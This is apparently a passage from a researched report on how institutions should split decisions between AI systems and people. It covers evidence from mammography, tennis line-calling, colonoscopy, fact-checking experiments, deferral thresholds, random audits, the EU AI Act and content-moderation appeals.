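
Putting AI first made the final decisions worse. They were correct in 80.8% of readings when AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Yet the second readers were more willing to correct the AI than a colleague. Comparing first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. (Doubling the odds is not the same as doubling the probability. If the odds go from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, the probability goes from 25% to 40%.)

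Both results can be true because the AI gave the second readers more mistakes to correct. Its readings were right 74.0% of the time, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. The researchers set the AI's threshold so it would find about as many cancers as a radiologist, but at that setting it also flagged many more healthy breasts.

Suppose that in 1,000 readings the AI makes 260 mistakes and a radiologist makes 155, and that the second reader corrects 35% of the AI's mistakes but only 20% of the radiologist's. These correction rates are invented, and the example ignores any new mistakes the second reader adds. After review, 169 of the AI's mistakes remain and 124 of the radiologist's, so patients are worse off with the AI reading first even though the second reader corrects a larger share of its mistakes.

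Telling second readers whether a person or the AI had gone first also raised the share of cases in which they corrected a first reader's mistake, from 13.6% to 19.1%. This is evidence against the idea that people simply defer to machines, although these readers had good reason to be sceptical because they had seen figures on the AI's performance and a summary of its common mistakes. Officials using RisCanvi may never have seen such information about their tool.

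However, scepticism also led second readers to dismiss real cancers. They did so in 13 readings where the AI had correctly marked the cancer, but never when a colleague had. If people distrust AI as a first reader, they may also distrust it as a checker, and much of the benefit of checking every case would then be lost.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a human first pass than its main result suggests. A radiologist always read second, after either AI or another radiologist, so the experiment never tested a radiologist reading first and AI second. The result also comes from one AI tool at one threshold, and a tool with fewer false alarms might have reversed the result for final accuracy. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and more than a third of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

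### How people decide when they know a machine will check them

All these experiments concern what people do after they see an AI's answer. People who decide first may also decide differently because they know an AI will check them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied this in professional tennis, where officials call each ball in or out. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have it decided in front of the crowd by Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras that tracks the ball. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm.

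Tennis suits this question unusually well because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed whether or not anyone challenged the call, and it had done so at some tournaments before challenges were allowed. The researchers could therefore count the officials' original mistakes both when their calls could be reviewed and when they couldn't. The data cover 698 men's matches, 109 of them played before review was introduced.

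In a paper last revised in November 2026, they report that officials began to call more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among those up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

The probable reason is that wrongly calling a ball in is easier and less embarrassing to correct than wrongly calling it out. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was really out, the point is normally over and the challenger wins it. But a call of "out" stops play, so if the ball was really in, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials' calls also shifted within matches, away from whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

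Officials showed no general sign of taking less care because their calls could be reviewed. On balls landing within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, which are very fast and hard to see, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

These estimates are uncertain. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. In the researchers' most cautious test, neither the 8.6-point rise nor the 4.1-point fall is statistically significant, but the contrast between balls just outside the line and those just inside it is. When the researchers looked only at tournaments with matches from both periods, the contrast shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer significant.

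If the finding is right, an institution can't estimate the value of an AI check by applying it to past decisions, because people will decide differently once the check is in place. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and correcting them has no drawbacks, review is worth about 32% more than such an estimate. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, review is worth less than the estimate. Similarly, staff at a benefits agency might approve more doubtful claims if its AI checked refusals more strictly than approvals.

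Hawk-Eye is also a useful test of appeals because it reviewed only the calls that players challenged. Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 33.8% of the balls wrongly called in and 21.6% of those wrongly called out, or about 28% overall. Most of the mistakes stood even though the players were watching closely, had a lot to gain, rarely ran out of challenges and could appeal to an almost perfect system. This is a strong argument for having the machine check every case when doing so takes few resources.

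### Whether people keep their skill

The claim that AI erodes human skill relies heavily on a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. After that, the tool was on some days and off others, following a random schedule.

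The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. When the tool was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was lower than the original rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

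Critics quickly pointed to other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever software they use. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker thought the work was solid but stressed that it was one study of one AI system.

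Budzyń and colleagues had listed the rise in workload among their study's limitations. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

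Doctors also disagreed about what such a fall would mean. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, preferred to call it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. They thought this was unsafe only if nobody kept the skills needed when the tool fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, were more worried, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel wall when AI was on, as if they were waiting for the software to mark something. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

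A larger prospective study has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma). The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment the first and last periods did not differ significantly.

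The two results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Some of the inexperienced doctors in their study also did few colonoscopies in the last period, so it could have missed a small effect. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. On this evidence, loss of skill is a reason to monitor staff but not a strong reason to reject AI in the first pass.

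The evidence doesn't clearly favour putting people first either. In both countries the AI marked growths while the doctor was looking for them, so doctors made the first pass with AI help. A doctor who must finish an unaided examination before seeing the AI's opinion gets more practice. But Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which physicians found fewer cancers when they expected AI support, and staff in a human-first system always expect it.

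Institutions can watch for this. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods when staff work without the AI. A human-first system already records an unaided judgment in every case, so a random audit of those judgments would show whether people were getting worse at making them. The audit would also have to include some cases that staff knew the AI would not check, to distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of effort.

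## The view that AI should close the clear cases and people take the rest

Under both views so far, a whole tier goes to AI or to people, although every tier contains some cases that almost anyone would get right and others that divide experts. Supporters of a third view would divide the work by case, with AI making the final decision wherever it is very likely to be right and people deciding the rest.

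*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Donahue and colleagues that supports this view. An institution that combines people and AI using only their overall accuracy generally can't do better than the more accurate of the two alone. To do better, it needs to know which cases each is good at.

For a yes-or-no question, the AI first estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a simple scheme that compares this probability with two thresholds. The AI closes a case as a "no" if the probability is below the lower threshold and as a "yes" if it is above the upper one. Anything in between goes to a person.

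An institution can also use a single threshold, so that AI closes only the cases on one side of it and people review the rest. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes DERM, a tool that analyses close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the NHS can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist's review. A dermatologist reviews any lesion that DERM flags as possible cancer or pre-cancer.

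Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses AI only to approve. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, one tool approves the eligibility of routine applicants for a visitor record and sends everyone else to an officer. It never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, and an officer still does the security checks and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, similar models have covered visitor visa applications from all countries since January 2022. Applicants don't have to contest a refusal made by a machine, but any mistake the tool makes is a wrongful approval, so applicants won't bring it to light by appealing.

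### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes and reviews. Suppose a mistake costs 100, a human review costs 2 and people err 3% of the time. A human decision then costs 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5 in expectation. If the AI has a probability *p* of being wrong, letting it close the case costs 100*p*, so it should do so only when *p* is below 5%. More generally, the AI should close a case alone if

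*p* < *h* + *r*/*C*

where *h* is the probability that a person would get the case wrong, *r* is the cost of a review and *C* is the cost of a mistake. The AI can be somewhat less accurate than a person and still be the better choice, because the institution saves the cost of the review. This allowance shrinks as mistakes become more serious. If a mistake cost 1,000, the threshold would be 3.2%.

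The two kinds of error often do different amounts of harm, so an institution may want two thresholds. Suppose that wrongly taking no action does 100 units of harm, wrongly acting does 20, and people still err 3% of the time in either direction. The AI should then dismiss a case alone only if the probability that it needs action is below about 2.7%, but it can act alone once that probability exceeds about 78%. It would be wrong in up to 22% of the cases just above the upper threshold, which is tolerable only because those mistakes do relatively little harm.

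Mistakes of the same kind can also differ in seriousness. In a Danish study of 1,961 patients' chest X-rays, publicised by the radiology society RSNA, researchers set an AI tool to catch the same share of abnormal X-rays as radiologists' reports did. The AI missed a critical finding in 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. An institution that counted every miss equally would have rated the two the same.

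In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) also account for delay. Each case sent to busy experts delays the cases behind it, so the AI should close more cases as the queue grows. If delay adds 3 to the cost of a human decision in the first example, that cost becomes 8 and the threshold rises to 8%. This is efficient, but whether a person reviews a case may then depend on how busy the office is that day.

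### Learning to defer

The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to err in every case. Older systems, following Chow (1970), made a similar assumption. They applied the same fixed penalty to every referral to a person, so the AI answered whenever its confidence was high enough, regardless of how well a person would have done.

Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which developers train a model to take account of the strengths and weaknesses of whoever will decide the cases it passes on. In their example, a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment should pass those cases to a doctor unless the doctor is even worse at recognising them. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases.

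Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the most accurate policy is for a model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Developers can adjust this rule to account for the time or money it takes to consult the expert. To train such a model, they need past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers and reward the model for choosing it in cases that the expert got right.

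Training a model to answer and to defer at the same time can work better than training it to answer everything and then sending its least confident cases to people. A simple model may be unable to learn every kind of case. If the human expert already handles the most common kind perfectly, the model should focus on the others, even though this would make it worse on its own.

Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated the experts in their chest X-ray experiment. To train a model to defer to its own staff, an institution needs their unaided decisions on a wide range of cases, which is a reason to have people decide every case for a while before dividing the work.

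### An experiment in fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the division of work experimentally. They paid members of the US public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could not. The researchers turned GPT-4o's output into a probability that each statement was true.

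In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI because they gave its answer too little weight. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance.

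The researchers used these results to work out the best policy. Under it, the AI closes cases when its probability is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people decide the rest with that probability shown to them. The researchers then tested this policy and four others on new participants.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI closes clear cases, people decide the rest | Yes | 74.9% |
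| AI closes clear cases, people decide the rest | No | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | Only as one of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | No | 68.9% |

The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every statement themselves after seeing the AI's probability. Average human time per statement, counting zero seconds for those the AI closed, fell by more than half, from about 45 seconds to 20.

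Whether people should see the AI's prediction depends on which cases they get. When they decided every case, seeing it made them 3.5 points more accurate. When the AI had already closed the clear cases, seeing it made a difference of only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Predictions the AI is uncertain about give people little useful information. An institution that divides the work this way could therefore hide the prediction with almost no loss of accuracy and avoid the anchoring that Agudo and colleagues found.

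Hiding the AI's prediction can improve decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI that rely partly on the same evidence. If the person treats the AI's prediction as independent, they count the shared evidence twice, and a weak AI then does more harm than good.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical rule combining the human and AI judgments in every case would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from dividing the work. This counts against paying people to judge every case and then having AI check their judgments. However, the people had seen the AI's probability before judging, so the result doesn't show how accurate it would be to combine two independent judgments.

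GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version of their paper, the researchers estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. At the costs in the first example, every 100 cases would need about 14 human reviews, costing 28, which would prevent 0.4 mistakes, saving 40. The human tier would therefore produce a net saving of only 12. If people decided every case while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

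The participants were amateurs judging politically neutral statements, and the researchers attributed their mistakes mainly to overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Professionals may behave differently. In an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident.

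### When the confidence scores are wrong

A threshold is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that among cases the AI rates 95% likely to be a "yes", about 95% are. Agarwal and colleagues achieved this by sorting GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. This requires a large set of cases with known answers.

If an institution has no such set, its experts can create one. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Answers that score below a threshold go back for another attempt. Extra attempts let more answers pass, but some of those answers are wrong. Before the system goes live, experts grade a sample of the answers that passed, and a statistical test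 selects a threshold and a number of attempts that keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

With a limit of 5%, the share of questions the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts graded more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or automated at most 1.3% of questions.

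The 5% threshold in the cost calculation applies to each case, so it differs from a limit on the average error rate. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of error in 900 cases and a 40% chance in another 100. If it closes all 1,000, it makes about 49 mistakes and stays within a 5% limit on the average. But its mistakes in the 100 difficult cases would cost about 4,000, while sending those cases to people would cost 500.

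Scores can also become unreliable as cases drift from the data used to train and calibrate the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recalibrating if the change is slow, but a sudden change is harder to handle. Gefter, a radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, argued that autonomous AI would need continuous, real-time detection of drift, which did not yet exist.

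Institutions can at least keep unfamiliar cases away from the AI. NICE's *Committee discussion*, from the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, reports that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM, for instance because they were under hair or on the palms or soles. Of two DERM studies that reported patients' skin types, one included no people with black skin and the other included only 1%. The committee therefore wanted a health professional to review DERM's results for people with black or brown skin until more data were available.

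An institution can also run the AI on current cases without acting on its answers, as Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) did in several centres for *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. This "silent trial" can reveal unfamiliar cases before the AI closes any, but not changes that come later.

### Confident mistakes that no person sees

Even a well-calibrated AI will be confidently wrong in some cases, and if it closes them, nobody looks again. NICE reports an estimate that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, adding human review could raise this to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. At that rate, 10,000 eligible lesions would include 600 cancers, of which DERM would miss about 30 alone and about 12 with human review.

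But reviewing every discharge is expensive. At two NHS trusts, DERM correctly cleared a little over 70% of the lesions that weren't cancer, and human reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of its proposed discharges. If the same happened with the 10,000 lesions, people would review about 6,600 discharges to find the 18 extra cancers. They would also keep roughly 3,000 patients on the urgent pathway, nearly all without cancer, so much of the saving would be lost.

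A cheaper safeguard is to tell discharged patients to keep watching the lesion and seek advice if it changes, as the NHS does. This gives them something like a right of appeal, though it works better for a mole, which they can see, than for a tumour on a mammogram.

When mistakes go unseen, the institution also can't learn how accurate its AI is. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, the institution finds out whether the AI was right only when a case goes to an expert. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of the cases it marks "high confidence", but happens to get the first 30 right. The institution may then let the AI close all such cases, and will get no evidence that this was a mistake.

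The proposed remedy is to use a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy. At each level of confidence, the estimate starts at zero and rises as experts' answers come in. The AI closes cases only once this estimate passes the threshold. But the method assumes that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If accuracy falls after the AI has started closing cases, the institution again can't detect the drop unless it also has people review a random sample of closed cases. IRCC says it routinely checks that its tools' results are consistent with applications that get a full human review.

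### Reviewers left with only the hard cases

People will get a larger share of their cases wrong once AI has taken the easy ones. In the fact-checking experiment, people who couldn't see the AI's probability correctly judged about 69% of all statements, but only about 64% of those the AI was unsure of.

The institution therefore has to use the human error rate for the cases people will receive. If people err 3% of the time overall but 10% of the time in difficult cases, a human decision in a difficult case has an expected loss of 12, and the AI should close the case whenever its own chance of error is below 12%. An institution that uses the overall rate will send people too many cases.

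A day of nothing but difficult cases is also tiring. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that earlier methods assume people are as accurate at the end of a session as at the start. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. Their system tracks how many cases a person has judged, gives more of the later cases to AI and limits the person's total workload.

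This method made more accurate decisions than earlier ones in tests, but the tired experts were simulated, with accuracy that first rose and then fell along a set curve. Real reviewers may tire at different rates, and an institution would need to measure this before relying on such a system. A workload limit is simpler to introduce, but it means AI must close some difficult cases or people must wait longer for a decision.

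## The view that people should oversee the system rather than each decision

The first three views rely on people to judge individual cases well. Supporters of a fourth view would rely on this much less. They want people to decide whether an institution should use an AI system, measure how often it is wrong, and change or withdraw it if the results are bad.

### Green's case against human oversight

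*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise.

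Some overseers trust the system too much. Police in London who supervised a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Others override the system in harmful ways. US judges have often rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies don't help much. In studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training.

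An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks catching those mistakes is harder than making the prediction oneself.

Human oversight sometimes works, but an institution can't assume that it will. Green mentions a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The radiologists who read mammograms after an AI tool were also more willing to correct it than to correct a colleague.

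Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score can't change any sentences, judges have no reason to use it. If it can, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough, and letting judges keep their discretion doesn't show that it was.

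Oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

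### Two stages of approval

Green would make agencies pass two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency would justify the algorithm in writing. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For all other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

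Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In the two mixed cases, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm would also have to show that people can do so. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the best arrangements with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring after launch, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

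In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on the proposed uses and effects, and the council votes after a public meeting. Green suggests that state and federal agencies could instead invite public comments and respond to them, as US agencies already do when they write regulations.

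Public approval doesn't guarantee a good decision, as Flint showed when it went back to human judgment about its water pipes. Under Green's process, residents would at least see the evidence before the vote, though they could still ignore it.

A more serious difficulty is that Green puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and leaves decisions with people by default in the mixed cases. That is sensible if people decide well, but many agencies have never measured how often their staff are wrong. These agencies should apply the same test to the existing process before comparing it with AI.

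### The MABA-MABA trap

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticize lawmakers for adding a person to an automated system without working out how the two will interact. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old habit of dividing tasks into those that "men are better at" and those that "machines are better at". A 1951 list for air traffic control, for example, gave repetitive tasks to machines and improvisation to people. Crootof, Kaminski and Price take no joint position on whether people or machines should decide.

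The lists contain some truth, but a combined system can fail in ways that neither part would alone. In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. The captain did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

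An institution that follows the third view makes this mistake if it divides cases between people and AI using separate accuracy figures for each. The fact-checking experiment avoided the mistake by testing the whole arrangement on new participants.

Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to say what the person is for. They describe nine roles, and one person may fill several.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
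|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix mistakes, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
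| "Warm body" | Keep a human job |
| Interface | Help people use the system |

These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs only to understand them. A person whose only job is to absorb blame needs no power at all, and Green thinks the Detroit investigators were in roughly that position.

How an institution should judge its appeals tier also depends on the tier's role. Reviewers who correct few mistakes may still give people reasons and a hearing, but these don't substitute for correcting mistakes if that is why the institution set up appeals.

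Crootof and colleagues point to US railway safety rules as a model for regulating the whole system. Designers of automatic train controls must allow for the operator's limited memory and attention, and companies must write down their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile where mistakes can't kill anyone.

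### How a random audit works

People who oversee a system need to know how often it is wrong. They can estimate this from a random audit but not from complaints, because the audit gives every decision the same chance of selection, including a tax return that the IRS accepts or a code change that a reviewer approves without comment.

Suppose an institution thinks about 2% of its decisions are wrong and wants to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of cases it must audit is

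*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. The institution can audit slightly fewer cases if the total is small, but this adjustment soon becomes negligible as the total grows.

| Decisions made | Cases to audit |
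|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,315 |
| 1 million | 3,003 |
| 100 million | 3,012 |

Auditing a random sample of 3,000 cases at half an hour each takes 1,500 hours, a little less than a year's work for one person. Spending one minute on each of 10 million decisions would take about 167,000 hours. This saving is the main attraction of random audits for an institution whose AI makes far more decisions than people could read.

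Large failures can be detected with even smaller samples. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that put the error rate of Michigan's MiDAS system at 93%, above Huq's figure of 85%. Even at 85%, a random sample of 50 fraud flags would have estimated the rate to within about 10 percentage points. One caseworker could have checked that sample in a week or two and shown that most of the flags were wrong.

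Greater precision requires a larger audit. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, about 12,000. An institution that wants to know which tier to give to AI might run both arrangements and compare them. If one gets 2% of decisions wrong and the other 2.5%, the institution would have to audit about 14,000 decisions from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The results also apply only to the period audited, so the institution must repeat the audit as the AI or the cases change.

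### What a random audit misses

A small sample will often contain no examples of a rare mistake, however severe. If an AI system wrongly cuts off someone's only income in one decision out of 10,000, this would happen to 1,000 people over 10 million decisions. An audit of 3,000 cases would have a 74% chance of including none of them. The institution would need to audit about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding even one. It would do better to audit a larger share of the decisions that could do the most harm, and to investigate every report of a serious mistake.

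The average error rate can also mask a higher rate in a small group. If a group accounts for 1% of decisions, an audit of 3,000 will include about 30 of its cases. If three of those are wrong, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the auditors can't tell whether the AI treats it unusually badly. Auditing 400 of the group's cases would narrow the margin of error to about 3 percentage points, but someone would have to suspect a problem with that group and have data on who belongs to it.

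The calculation also assumes that auditors can recognise a mistake. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and auditors notice 90% of the mistakes but wrongly object to 1% of the correct decisions. They will report an error rate of

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%

A larger sample won't fix this, because it only makes the wrong figure more precise. Institutions can reduce the problem by having two auditors judge each case without seeing the original decision, which also keeps them from anchoring on it.

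Sometimes nobody can know whether a decision was right. If a judge detains a defendant who would have committed no crime if released, an auditor can't discover the mistake, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done. An audit can still check whether the judge had accurate information and followed the rules, but not whether the prediction was right.

### What it does for the person wronged

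The obvious objection to overseeing only the system is that it offers no remedy to someone whose case was decided wrongly. If an institution makes 10 million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, it wrongs 200,000 people. An audit of 3,000 cases will find about 60 of them. Green's two stages don't help the rest, since they determine whether an agency may use an algorithm but provide no way to challenge an individual decision.

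Green replies in part that a right to human review after a decision is a poor remedy. It puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it, and the harm continues while they wait. These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but they don't justify taking appeals away from people who can use them.

An institution can use both audits and appeals. An appeal can correct one person's decision, while an audit can estimate how many decisions were wrong, and so what share of them appeals corrected. If an audit suggests that 200,000 decisions were wrong and appeals corrected 20,000 of them, that share is about 10%.

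Evidence about the whole system can also lead to remedies for people who never complained. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to an Associated Press report that Crootof and colleagues cite. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding. Green would want evidence that human involvement helps, since many findings had been wrong even when people took part.

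### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law still relies heavily on individual overseers. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. The article doesn't generally require a person to review every decision.

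Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it might not have prevented an arrest like the one in Detroit.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The evidence Green cites suggests that awareness alone won't protect them from it. Much will depend on how regulators test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An experiment would be needed to show whether people press a stop button when they should, since a checklist could confirm only that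 the button exists.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

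Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt from the requirement unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

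## Do appeals find the first tier's mistakes? Evidence from content moderation

The AI Act relies on overseers to notice a machine's mistakes, while the Digital Services Act relies more on users. They can appeal when a platform removes their post, closes their account or refuses to act on something they reported. Software makes most of these first decisions, so platforms' appeal figures are the best large-scale evidence on what happens when AI decides first and people hear appeals.

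### How an appeal works

An appeal usually starts with the platform's explanation of its decision, which Article 17 of the Act calls a statement of reasons. The statement must tell the user how to appeal (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*). Platforms also send these statements to a public database. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own rules rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal. Most appeals are therefore about whether a platform applied its own rules correctly.

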